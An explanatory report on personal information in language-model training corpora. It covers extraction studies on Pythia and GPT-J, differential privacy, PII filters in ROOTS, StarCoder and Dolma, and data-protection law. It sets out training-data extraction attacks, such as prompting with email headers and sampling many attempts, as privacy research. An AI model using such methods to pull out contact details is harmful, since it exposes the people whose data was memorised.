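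Luo and colleagues also prompted the models with people's names but not the original text. At most 0.06% of these prompts produced the right email address, and about 80% of the correct ones were Gmail addresses, usually built from the person's name in a standard way. The researchers conclude that hints explain reported leaks better than memorisation does.

One of their results fits that conclusion less well. When they asked for lists of contact details, the largest model wrote 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, and the prompt contained no hints that could explain them. They call this negligible because it is less than 0.3% of what the model wrote. Chance might explain the phone numbers. If a country has a billion possible numbers and three million of them are in the corpus, a random guess would match one of them 0.3% of the time.

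The 19.6% for Pythia and the 1.08% for mGPT can both be correct, because the models and test samples differ. The largest mGPT model covers 61 languages, and the pages in its test each named a single person and gave that person's contact details, whereas the Pile sample came from many kinds of source. Repetition may account for much of the gap, since only 2% of the listed Enron addresses occur just once in the Pile, but neither study reports how many copies its test items had.

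The main disagreement is about what an exact match means. Subramani, Ghate and Diab did not check their prompts for hints, so some of the 42 email addresses may be guesses. Some of the 18 IP addresses may be standard ones such as 192.168.1.1, which appears in many manuals and identifies nobody. Luo and colleagues risk the opposite error of mistaking memorization for guessing, because a high score shows only that a guess was possible. If a model had seen an address 500 times and the prompt named its owner, they would still attribute a correct answer to the hint.

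A better test compares training items with similar items that the model was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with Wikipedia passages and the open model OLMo 2 32B. The model completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from its training data and about 1.84% of those written after its training ended, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. With 50-token passages, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, but the 0.04% came from a passage that turned out to be in the training data.

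Email addresses and phone numbers are much closer to ten tokens long than to 50. If a quarter of Pythia's correct email addresses were also predictable, about 32 of the 42 would be memorised. The predictable share could well be higher for email addresses, since many contain their owner's name. An easy way to check would be to give Pythia the same kind of prompt from pages published after the Pile was built. Luo and colleagues tested unseen items and found that their models could complete those too when the hints were strong.

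Random strings allow a cleaner test of whether a model was trained on particular data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses strings such as cryptographic hashes, which occur naturally in training corpora and which nobody can guess. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the original strings than to the new ones, it must have been trained on them. A similar test might work for phone numbers, comparing them with other numbers from the same area code.

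Without such controls, tests for whether a given text was in a model's training data are unreliable. Rossi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most of these tests do no better than guessing once the seen and unseen texts are truly alike. Luo and colleagues tried eight of the tests on texts with email addresses, and the scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is guessing. People who suspect that one of these models trained on their email address could not reliably find out with these tests.

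The Enron experiments suggest that models trained on the Pile memorized some contact details. Khaderi and colleagues tested three of these models, including Pythia-12B, and didn't count any email address or phone number that was already in the model's input. This removed 29 to 53% of the matches, though the input may have contained partial hints for some of the rest. Given Makhlouf and colleagues' blank email header, which contains no name, GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 real addresses per run of 5,000 prompts. Some could be guesses that follow Enron's usual first.last format, but guessing can't easily explain why the models recovered addresses with 50 or more occurrences about 160 times as often as addresses with one.

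So 13.6% probably overstates how much of the test set Pythia had memorised, though nobody has measured by how much. The near-zero rate in the mGPT study can't be extended to information that appears dozens of times in the corpus. A model that guesses an address correctly also exposes someone's contact details, and deleting the address from the corpus would not prevent this.

### The effect of other people's data

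Whether a model reproduces one person's email address can depend on which other people's addresses it trained on. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each in only one place. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the result, which means they trained the finished model further on this smaller dataset. They saved copies of the model during fine-tuning and gave each one 25,000 short prompts taken at random from Common Crawl.

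The model didn't produce up to a third of the memorised addresses soon after training on them, but did so later, after it had trained on other text. The later text usually contained similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases and repeated the relevant stretch of training without the text that resembled those addresses. The model then produced only ten of them. A privacy test of a finished model can therefore miss information that the model will produce after further training.

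Adding more people's addresses also put the existing ones at greater risk of extraction. A model fine-tuned on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, while one fine-tuned on all of them produced 283. Among the addresses in every version of the dataset, the number extracted rose more than sevenfold from the smallest version to the largest.

Removing addresses also exposed others. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model had produced, restarted fine-tuning from the beginning and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not, and new ones stopped appearing only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining without any deletions exposed fewer, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the effect. The original model had already assigned a relatively high probability to the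 newly exposed addresses, and they seem to have appeared once the most likely ones were gone.

All of this happened during fine-tuning on small datasets. In the tests that added addresses, the models also trained on the data three times. Nobody has shown how large these effects are when a developer trains a model from scratch on trillions of tokens.

### Why 2.5 million is not a count of people at risk

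Subramani, Ghate and Diab estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, and the largest Pythia model reproduced 19.6% of those they tested. It is tempting to multiply the two:

12,623,478 × 19.6% ≈ 2.5 million

They don't make this calculation themselves. The uncertainty in the 19.6% alone gives a range of 1.9 to 3.2 million, but the bigger problem is that the result isn't a count of people.

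The 12.6 million are instances, and one address can account for hundreds of them. In the Enron data, the models recovered 2.1% of the listed addresses, but those addresses account for 9.6% of the instances if each address occurs the minimum number of times for its row in the table above. The share is higher because the recovered addresses have far more copies than the rest. On the same assumption, they average about 36 copies each. If the whole Pile were like that, 2.5 million instances would come from about 70,000 addresses. The Enron emails are probably more repetitive than most of the Pile, so the number of addresses could be much higher than 70,000, but it would still be well below 2.5 million.

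The sample also wasn't proportional to the corpus, so 19.6%, an unweighted average over the correct email detections, may differ from the rate for the whole Pile. Suppose one category of source supplied a fifth of those detections, and the model reproduced 60% of that category's addresses and 10% of the rest. The average would be 20%. If that category held only 5% of the Pile's email addresses, the rate for the whole Pile would be 12.5%, and the product would fall to about 1.6 million.

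The test also assumes that an attacker has the text that came just before the address. Someone who has that text often has the whole page and doesn't need the model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures how often OLMo 3 32B and two smaller open models reproduce training text of any kind, not just personal information. When prompted with the openings of training documents, the models reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text in 9.0 to 13.6% of outputs, compared with 0.4 to 0.9% when prompted with everyday sentences. With no prompt, the share was as high as 41% for OLMo 3, but most of the long matches the researchers inspected for that model were coding exercises and other code.

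But an attacker doesn't always need the original text. Makhlouf and colleagues extracted 413 email addresses per run from GPT-J-6B by prompting it with the openings of real emails. A blank header worked almost as well for email addresses, but less than half as well for phone numbers.

Many of the addresses are already public, and some belong to organisations. If an address is still on its owner's website, a model that repeats it adds little to what a search engine shows. The model matters more if the owner has taken the page down, because the address may remain in the model. The Pythia test doesn't separate these cases.

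Some errors lead to underestimates instead. The figure of 12.6 million leaves out addresses that the detector missed, and the test allowed only one answer per prompt. Sampling many answers extracts more, up to a limit. Cooper and colleagues estimate that 100,000 attempts per passage would recover 12.3% of the novel *The Da Vinci Code* from the model Llama 3.1 70B. They also estimate, from a comparison with unseen text, that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but often too weakly for any realistic number of attempts to extract it.

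Counting the people at risk would require a sample of distinct addresses belonging to individuals, weighted to match the corpus, and prompts that an attacker could plausibly have. No published study of the Pile has done this.

### What developers report

Google has tested some of its models for memorised personal information. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 50. They then ran a commercial Google detector with deliberately broad rules over the memorised outputs and found no personal information. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result from a test of more than 700,000 documents. Newer models have since replaced Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5.

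These results don't contradict the Pythia test, because they measure something different. A model that reproduces an email address correctly but then continues with different words would fail to match the 50 tokens, so its output would never reach the detector. Match length makes a large difference; in Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test, OLMo 2 completed ten times as many 10-token passages as 50-token passages.

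The strength of a finding of zero also depends on how many memorised outputs the researchers checked, which is much smaller than the number of documents tested. If 700,000 prompts produced 700 memorised outputs and none contained personal information, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the share of memorised outputs that contain it. With 70 memorised outputs, the upper bound would be about 4%.

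Tests with single prompts may miss some leaks in chatbots. Khaderi and colleagues held ten-turn conversations with models connected to a search system, which added Wikipedia passages to each prompt. The added passages reduced the number of Enron contact details in the answers, but keeping the earlier turns in the model's input raised that number again by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9. Random passages of the same length, with the earlier turns cleared, produced 91 to 99.5% of the reduction, so most of the protection came from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content.

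### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect a model. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one item. A randomised training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

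P(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ E) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In practice, developers limit each training example's influence on every update and then add random noise.

Google used this method for the entire initial training of VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including a passage can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times its value without the passage, plus δ. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain phone number without the passage, its chance with the passage would be at most about 7.4 in a million.

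However, the guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Copies count as separate sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the bound multiplies to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which would allow the one-in-a-million chance to become a certainty. The guarantee is therefore weakest for information with many copies, which is also what models memorise most. It is a worst-case limit, though, and actual leakage may be far lower. When the developers tested about a million training passages with the same 50-token method, they detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

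The cost is a much less capable model. The table shows scores on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers say that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training data of Gemma 2. The large loss on TriviaQA is expected, because limiting what a model learns from any single passage also makes it harder for the model to learn facts that appear in only a few passages.

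Cebere and colleagues say that few developers use differential privacy in large-scale training because of this loss of performance and because rebuilding their data-processing systems is expensive. Outsiders can instead try to measure how much an ordinary model leaks, but only if they allow for differences between the training texts and the texts they compare them with. If all the training texts are books from before 2020 and all the others are from after 2023, vocabulary alone will distinguish them, and a model that leaks nothing will appear to leak a lot.

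## What the estimates imply for filtering

Differential privacy takes effect during training, but builders can instead remove personal information from the corpus beforehand. Subramani, Ghate and Diab say that few do, and that those who do mostly search for text patterns because models are too slow to run on a whole corpus.

### What builders have removed

The BigScience research collaboration assembled the 1.6-terabyte corpus ROOTS to train the language model BLOOM. OSCAR, a collection of Common Crawl text, supplied 38% of it, and the builders selected most of the other sources themselves. According to *BLOOM* (2022), they redacted only OSCAR, which they judged to carry the highest privacy risk. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) lists what they used patterns to find: email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses, and long identifiers such as phone and card numbers, but not names.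 The patterns were an early version of those that Subramani's team ran on C4, where one in 200 card-number matches was correct. BLOOM's developers accepted that some matches would be wrong.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that BLOOM was trained on the redacted text, but that the stored dataset still contains the original. Researchers can apply for access to the dataset.

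Source code needs a different detector because it contains passwords and keys. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports that neither pattern matching nor commercial software worked well enough for BigCode, the project that built the code-writing model StarCoder. The project paid 1,399 crowdworkers to label 12,000 short code files and trained its own detector, StarPII. *StarCoder* (2023) compares StarPII with pattern matching on files held back from training.

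| Type | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | StarPII: precision | StarPII: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| IP address | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Key | 4% | 49% | 62% | 81% |
| Password | – | – | 71% | 96% |
| Name | – | – | 86% | 97% |

The patterns did nearly as well as StarPII on email addresses but were almost useless on keys. The estimate of StarPII's recall on keys is based on only 118 examples, so the Wilson interval runs from 73% to 87%. StarPII's precision was probably lower on the full corpus, because the team had selected more than half of the labelled files as likely to contain personal information.

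The team replaced most of what StarPII found with a placeholder, and each IP address with one of five invented addresses. They did not use StarPII for usernames, because about half of its username detections were wrong. Instead, they replaced each participant's username with a number in discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a reader can still tell who is replying to whom. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how the team used StarPII again but removed fewer types of personal information from some sources, such as only email addresses from research papers.

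Dolma's builders masked the personal information on web pages with five or fewer items and deleted pages with six or more. *Dolma* describes different rules for other sources. The builders deleted any Reddit post with a match, because posts are short, and any code file in which a secret scanner found a credential. They used the research papers in peS2o without further filtering, so most of the estimated 418,000 email addresses in those papers are probably in Dolma too.

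Dolma's builders report that they masked personal information in 0.02% of web documents and deleted 0.001% of them. These shares are surprisingly small. Elazar and colleagues count about 28 million email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in C4. Even at six per document, these would appear in 1.3% of its documents. In the Slovak part of FineWeb2, masking email addresses alone affected 3.74% of sampled documents. Dolma's patterns may have missed most of the items, or the paper may have printed the fraction 0.02, which is 2%, as 0.02%.

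Corpus builders have since begun to use slower detectors. According to Minamoto and colleagues, the builders of the Common Corpus replaced whatever Presidio and some extra patterns flagged. The Stack v3, one of the newest open corpora, again uses StarPII for its training version.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the builders of Dolma 3 filtered a set of 156 million PDFs by running Gemma 3 12B on the first page of each. They used it to look for information that is sensitive by itself, such as government identity numbers and login details, and for biographical, medical, location, job or education details linked to a particular person. The builders point out that a bank statement can contain the same name and employer as an acceptable document, so the kind of document matters as well as the strings in it. Checking only the first page takes less compute, but it would miss a list of patients in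 an appendix.

### What a filter leaves and what it discards

If a builder drops every flagged document, two formulas give the result:

cases left = documents × prevalence × (1 − recall)

clean documents lost = documents × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the running example of one billion documents, 0.1% contain personal health information. A filter with 80% recall and 99% specificity leaves 200,000 of these in the corpus and discards about 10 million clean documents. The table compares this filter with three invented alternatives. The last one runs a better model on the flagged documents and discards only those it confirms, which are 90% of the true cases and 5% of the clean documents.

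| Filter | Precision | Cases left | Clean documents lost | Share of corpus dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 99% specificity | 7.4% | 200,000 | 9,990,000 | 1.1% |
| 95% recall, 95% specificity | 1.9% | 50,000 | 49,950,000 | 5.1% |
| 50% recall, 99.99% specificity | 83% | 500,000 | 99,900 | 0.06% |
| 80% recall, 99% specificity, then a second model | 59% | 280,000 | 499,500 | 0.12% |

Most published audits report only precision, so the filter with 83% precision would look best in them, but it leaves ten times as many cases in the corpus as the filter with 1.9% precision. A detector with 7.4% precision gives a nearly worthless raw count, but using it as a filter removes about 1% of the corpus. Builders with plenty of text can tolerate many false alarms, so they most need to know a filter's recall.

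Minamoto and colleagues' figures show the same trade-off on real text. Dropping the 1,216 texts that all three of their language models flagged would discard 0.05% of the sample and remove only about a seventh of the sensitive texts that Gemma found. Dropping everything Gemma flagged would remove all of those sensitive texts but discard 2.8% of the sample. In the full corpus of 184 million texts, this would discard about 5.1 million, of which roughly 560,000 would be sensitive.

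A filter that removes a small share of a corpus can still remove a large share of the pages on one subject. A detector of health information, for example, tends to raise false alarms on pages about health. Suppose the billion documents include 20 million clean health pages, and half of the 10 million false alarms are among them. The filter then removes a quarter of those pages but only 1% of the corpus. C4's filter for obscene words had a similar effect on pages that mention sexual orientation.

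### Dumps and repeated strings

Deleting the documents with the most detections removes more detections per document lost than any other rule. In C4, which has 365 million documents, deleting the top 100 would remove about 100,000 detections or more, including those in the lists of voters and of mobile numbers. Some of the 100 are false alarms, such as lists of product codes, but deleting them does the model little harm.

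However, the rule barely reduces the total, so a builder who wants to remove most phone numbers still has to deal with millions of ordinary pages.

Reducing what a model memorises requires a different rule. Most of the email addresses that models recovered in the Enron test were heavily repeated, so masking only the most repeated addresses might prevent a large share of extractions. However, removing some addresses can lead a model to reproduce others. This rule would also require counting each string across the whole corpus, which is simple for email addresses.

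Removing duplicate text has some of the same effect. The ROOTS team found that about 22% of the OSCAR text, by bytes, repeated long passages from elsewhere in it, even after exact copies of documents were removed. They cut these repeats partly because earlier research had shown that deduplication reduces memorisation.

### Masking, replacing, blurring and excluding sites

| Method | Example | What remains | Main cost |
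|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the document | Dolma 3's PDFs | Missed documents and copies elsewhere | All the clean text in the document |
| Masking the string | ROOTS, Dolma, FineWeb2 | The text around the string | Damage from false matches |
| Inventing a replacement | StarCoder's IP addresses | The text around the string | The invented item may belong to someone |
| Blurring faces | CommonPool | Missed faces, names and captions | Lost detail near faces |
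| Excluding a site | Site-wide opt-outs | Copies on other sites | Every clean page on the site |

Masking suits email addresses and phone numbers, where the string itself causes the exposure. It protects sensitive information much less. If a page says that Maria Lopez of 12 Elm Street has epilepsy and gives her email address, masking the email address still leaves her name, street address and diagnosis, so dropping the page is safer.

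A false match usually does less harm under masking than under dropping, because the page loses only a few characters. Code is an exception, because masking every string in The Stack that Elazar and colleagues' pattern matched as a phone number would overwrite some 460 million ordinary numbers. Dolma's builders also applied their web rules to code from The Stack, and according to Subramani, Ghate and Diab, these rules used Elazar and colleagues' detectors. Dolma's code may therefore have lost many harmless numbers, along with whole files that contained six or more. The builders had already removed data-heavy file types, which would have limited the damage.

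An invented replacement keeps the text natural. It also partly protects items the detector missed, because a reader can't tell which details are real. But an invented phone number may be somebody's actual number. StarCoder's five replacement IP addresses avoid this problem because they can't be reached from the public internet.

CommonPool's released table gives the position of every detected face so that the faces can be blurred. Hong and colleagues point out that the positions also help anyone who wants to collect faces. Blurring does not change the captions, including those that name the person in the picture.

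Excluding a few sites can remove a lot of personal information. Dropping the three image-hosting domains that supplied most of the confirmed résumés would cut the estimate for all of CommonPool from 168,000 to 34,000. Hong and colleagues don't report how many other images these domains supply, but the filter could also discard many unrelated images, because such hosts carry pictures of every kind. A better target is a site that publishes little except personal information, like the reverse phone lookup site in C4.

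Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away. CommonPool's download tool follows such a request when it is attached to an individual image but ignores the robots.txt file, where owners usually state a rule for their whole site. An owner would therefore have to attach the request to every image. Hong and colleagues recommend that tools check robots.txt at the time of each download.

### The cost to model quality

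According to Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's curators trained image-text models with and without face blurring and got similar benchmark results. The ImageNet experiment also found only a small average loss in performance, but the loss was much larger for objects near the face. CommonPool's similar overall results therefore don't rule out larger losses on particular tasks. Models trained on blurred CommonPool images could still guess race and gender much better than chance. The curators suggest that the models used cues outside the face, or that the blurring missed some faces.

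For text, Dolma reports no difference between masking personal information and deleting the documents that contained it, in tests on models of 1.2 billion parameters. This was expected, since the rules affected so few documents. The result doesn't show what would happen if a filter removed 5% of a corpus.

Their test of a filter for toxic and sexual text is more informative about large losses. They compared a setting that removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text with one that removed 29 to 35%. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally scored higher, but the builders chose the lighter setting because the heavier one would have left them with too little text. The scores suggest that losing 1 or even 5% of documents to a privacy filter would do little harm if the losses were spread evenly. The comparison is only a rough guide, though, because toxic text may be worse training material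 than pages with contact details.

None of these experiments tested removing names, which would probably harm a model the most. Many of the names in C4 belong to authors and politicians, and a model trained without them would know much less about the world.

Running a model-based detector may take less compute than its reputation suggests. StarPII needed 800 GPU-hours to process 815 gigabytes of code and discussion, about 0.25% of the 320,256 GPU-hours used to train StarCoderBase, the first StarCoder model. Dolma considered Presidio too slow for its corpus, which had 27.7 terabytes of web text after the first cleaning steps. At StarPII's speed, processing that text would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, a serious expense for a university but a small one for a company training a large model. This estimate applies only to a small detector, and a 12-billion-parameter model such as the one used for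 Dolma 3 would need far more compute per page.

### Whether to filter, gather less or protect the model

Subramani, Ghate and Diab recommend that builders filter and anonymise pretraining corpora aggressively. Their main evidence is that even the smallest model they tested reproduced some personal information from the unfiltered Pile. Removing a phone number from a corpus keeps a model trained on it from memorising the number, and also keeps the number from anyone who downloads the corpus. But they didn't train a model on a filtered Pile, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also didn't measure their detectors' recall, which largely determines how much personal information an aggressive filter would miss.

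Hong and colleagues doubt that filtering can ever be enough, because in a corpus of 12.8 billion samples, a failure rate of 0.1% still means millions of possible exposures. CommonPool supports their view, since its curators tried to protect people and still left at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. They also worry that an incomplete filter may give developers a false sense that they have complied with the law. They want developers to stop scraping indiscriminately, define narrower purposes for models and ask for consent. Their examples include Mozilla's Common Voice, for which volunteers record their own speech, and the Common Corpus, whose two trillion tokens are free of copyright or under permissive licences.

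The second example is weaker because a licence gives only the writer's permission, and the text may be about somebody else. The builders of the Common Corpus still found it necessary to run Presidio. The email addresses in peS2o also show that a carefully chosen source can contain plenty of personal information. Choosing sources carefully probably reduces the amount, especially of leaked documents and phone lists, but the text still needs filtering. Volunteer recordings avoid more of the problem, though nobody has shown that consenting contributors could supply trillions of words.

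Subramani, Ghate and Diab cite experiments by Borkar and colleagues as evidence that filtering also protects the items a filter misses, while Hong and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that removal can make a model memorise what is left. The experiments support the first claim when a model is trained on fewer addresses from the start, and the second when addresses it has already reproduced are deleted. This favours removing as much as possible before training over deleting individual items afterwards.

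A third approach is to leave the corpus largely alone and protect people through the model. Hong and colleagues list several options for existing models, including machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, and blocking outputs that can be traced to personal data. They cite Lee's argument that such measures may make it unnecessary to destroy a model trained on improper data. The best evidence for protection during training comes from VaultGemma. Its developers detected no memorisation, but the protection made the model much less capable. Blocking outputs reduces ability less but is easier to get around. For example, a check for exact matches would miss an email address that the model writes with "at" instead of @.

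Protections applied to a model don't protect anyone from a person who reads the training corpus itself. This matters more for openly released corpora such as CommonPool, which people have downloaded many times, than for a corpus that never leaves a company. A builder who plans to publish a corpus should therefore filter it, even if the model trained on it will have other protections.

On present evidence, masking email addresses and phone numbers in web text is easy to justify because the detectors are fast, recall on standard formats seems high and masking has almost no effect on the model's performance. For health information and criminal records, a high-recall filter that drops whole documents is probably worth losing 1 or 2% of a corpus, provided the builder checks which topics lose the most documents. Neither filter is thorough enough to justify calling a corpus free of personal information.

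### What to measure, and how many documents to read

Before filtering, a corpus builder needs to know the prevalence of each type of personal information and the filter's recall, separately for each main source and language. If recall is around 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points requires about 250 documents that truly contain the item. Phone numbers may appear in about 5% of web pages, so a random sample of 5,000 pages would include about that many. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the sample would need about 250,000 pages.

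Collecting the 250 examples with another detector, or writing them artificially, favours easy cases. Presidio, for example, scored perfectly on synthetic CVs but not on REDACT. A stratified sample avoids this bias, as long as it includes some of the lowest-scoring documents.

The builder should also read about 400 of the documents the filter would drop. In the running example, this would give an estimated precision for the filter of 7.4%, plus or minus 2.6 points. Sorting the false alarms by subject and source would show whether they are mostly health advice or mostly pages in one language.

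Running the same detector again after filtering can't show how much the filter missed, because the detector has already removed everything it can find. People have to read a random sample of the remaining documents. In the running example, the filter lowers the prevalence from 0.1% to 0.02%, so a sample of 5,000 documents would contain about one case. A sample of 25,000 would typically contain five, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.047% on the remaining prevalence. If the original prevalence is well known, that is enough to conclude that the filter removed more than half of the cases. Reading the larger sample would take one person about ten weeks at a minute per document.

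To measure how much filtering lowers a model's quality, a builder can train two small models on the same number of tokens, one from the filtered corpus and one from the unfiltered corpus. The tests should include whatever the filter is most likely to damage, such as medical questions if it removes health information, or code containing long numbers if it removes phone numbers. The builder can also prompt both models with the text that preceded a few thousand email addresses in the unfiltered corpus and compare how often each model reproduces the addresses. None of the builders described here has reported this comparison.

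## What data-protection and disclosure law asks about a corpus

Filtering reduces the personal information in a corpus, but European privacy law still applies if anyone in it remains identifiable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person and sets no minimum number of people. Other laws have thresholds or exempt information that is already public. Hong and colleagues compared the GDPR with the laws of California and Oregon in their CommonPool audit. The table adds Japan to their comparison.

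| | Who has to comply | Information already public | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Organisations of any size within the law's reach | Covered | Prohibited unless a specific condition applies, such as explicit consent |
| California | Businesses with revenue above about $25 million, or that trade in personal information on a large scale | Much of it exempt | Residents can limit its use |
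| Oregon | Organisations, including non-profits, that handle the data of 100,000 residents (25,000 for some data sellers) | Much of it exempt | Opt-in consent |
| Japan | Organisations that handle personal information in the course of business | Covered | Consent to acquire it, with exceptions for some published information |

### One person or many

One confirmed résumé is as useful as an estimate of 136,000 for deciding whether the GDPR applies to a corpus, so an auditor needs a few reliable finds and doesn't need to know recall. Proving that a corpus contains no personal data is much harder, because a sample with no hits only puts an upper limit on the prevalence. Partial cleaning doesn't prove it either. Hong and colleagues point out that a photograph with a blurred face is still personal information if the caption names the person.

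The law also applies to organisations outside Europe if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. European regulators applied it to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs for facial recognition.

Once the GDPR applies, an organisation needs a legal basis for using the information. Builders of web corpora haven't asked anyone for consent, so they usually have to rely on "legitimate interests". They can do so only if their interest is lawful, they really need the information, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh their own.

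The amount of personal information matters for the second and third of these. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, tells authorities to weigh the volume of personal information in a model against less intrusive ways of achieving the same purpose. Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone could show that a general image-text model needs 136,000 résumés. A developer might answer that it needs the corpus and can't separate out the résumés, but that answer gets weaker as filters get cheaper. Running the StarPII filter already cost very little compared with training StarCoder.

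The balance also depends on what people could expect. Most of the résumé images with a dated web record were online before 2022, when few people could have foreseen that their résumé would be used to train an image generator. The GDPR separately requires a written impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk, for example because it involves sensitive information on a large scale. Estimates of prevalence are useful evidence for both the balance and the impact assessment.

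Counts of personal information are less useful for the GDPR's "special categories", which include health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests to process this information must also meet a specific condition. The condition most relevant to web text covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. A musician's announcement of their own tumour would probably meet it. A hospital photograph in CommonPool whose caption gives a child's name and medical condition would not, unless the child had posted it. A count of health information can't show whether the condition is met, because that depends on who published each item.

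There is also an exception for research, but Hong and colleagues think that a company training a commercial product probably can't use it.

Some of the information that this field calls sensitive falls outside the law's special categories. Criminal records are covered by a separate article. Children's information gets extra protection but isn't a special category, although Hong and colleagues include it in one passage and correctly exclude it in another. Photographs of faces count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means to identify people. The 100 million or more unblurred faces in CommonPool are therefore personal information, but they don't all fall under the stricter rule for special categories.

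### The "publicly available" exemption

California's law doesn't cover information from government records. It also exempts information that a business has a "reasonable basis" to believe the person lawfully made public, or that comes from widely distributed media. The exemption doesn't extend to posts for a restricted audience, or to biometric data collected without the person's knowledge. Oregon's exemption is similar.

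Hong and colleagues argue that these exemptions can't cover a whole scraped corpus. A crawler collects whatever it can open without checking who posted a page or for which audience, so its operator has no reasonable basis to believe the people concerned made the information public. Their audit gives the argument some support. Most of the confirmed résumés came from image-hosting domains, where the uploader is often not the person a file describes. One large source of links now requires a login, and nobody can tell whether it did when Common Crawl visited.

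The argument is convincing for leaked documents and for things people post about each other, but weaker for the corpus as a whole. If a page opens without a password, that is some reason to think its author meant it to be public, and a news site is clearly widely distributed media. Hong and colleagues accept that some of CommonPool is probably exempt. Legal status would then vary from item to item, and neither a developer nor a regulator can check billions of items, so a lot depends on who has the burden of proof.

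Hong and colleagues propose that states exclude scraped information from the exemption unless the developer can show that the person put no limit on the audience, that the person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse, and that the site's terms permitted scraping. Hardly any page in a web corpus could pass this test, so in practice the amendment would end the exemption for AI training. Hong and colleagues also want state attorneys general to bring cases under the existing wording.

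They read Oregon's law on children's data too broadly. They say a developer can't avoid the consent requirement by taking a child's details from a public website, because the law treats all children's data as sensitive. But by their own account, Oregon defines sensitive data as a kind of personal data, and personal data excludes publicly available information. The definition of sensitive data also covers only a "known child", and a developer who has never looked at the images may not know that any particular child appears in them.

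Oregon's threshold of 100,000 residents is the only number in these laws that an audit could test. Hong and colleagues say that a corpus with billions of items would easily exceed it, but they give no estimate. A rough estimate can be made from CommonPool, where about 16% of images, or some two billion, contain real faces. Oregon has about 0.05% of the world's population, so if its residents appeared in proportion, they would be in about a million images. Counting only the 109 million images with no blurring gives about 57,000. The true figures are probably higher, because Americans are over-represented on the web, but one person can appear in many images and the exemption would remove some of them. Hong and colleagues' claim is therefore probably right for the unblurred corpus but uncertain for the blurred one.

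### Japan's instructions to OpenAI

Japanese law requires consent to acquire "special care-required" information, a category that covers medical histories, criminal records and similar facts. Exceptions include information published by the person concerned, public bodies or the press.

In June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission issued a notice to OpenAI about the data it collects for training. It told the company to try to avoid collecting sensitive personal information without consent, to remove as much as possible, as soon as possible, of whatever it had collected, and to delete or de-identify any it still found before making a training dataset. OpenAI also had to respect requests not to collect from particular sites, unless it had a good reason to refuse.

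The notice set no acceptable level of prevalence. To judge whether a developer had reduced the information "as far as possible", a regulator would need to know the filter's recall. The amount of information involved could be large, since the Japanese corpus that Minamoto and colleagues studied had roughly 86,000 to 560,000 texts containing sensitive information about a named person.

In 2025 the commission proposed dropping the consent requirement for published sensitive information that an organisation uses only to produce statistics. It said that producing statistics could include developing AI. Under such a rule, why an organisation uses the information would matter more than how much sensitive text its corpus contains.

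### Whether training on published information harms anyone

The best reply to Hong and colleagues is that training on published information harms very few people. Anyone with a search engine can already find the information. Developers want a model to learn language and general facts, not a stranger's phone number, and models rarely reproduce details that occur only once, as the Enron tests showed. Asking millions of people for consent would be impossible, so a strict rule would prevent useful models to avoid a small harm. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which takes this side of the debate, supports giving AI development an explicit basis in the GDPR, with an exception for sensitive information that appears in training data incidentally.

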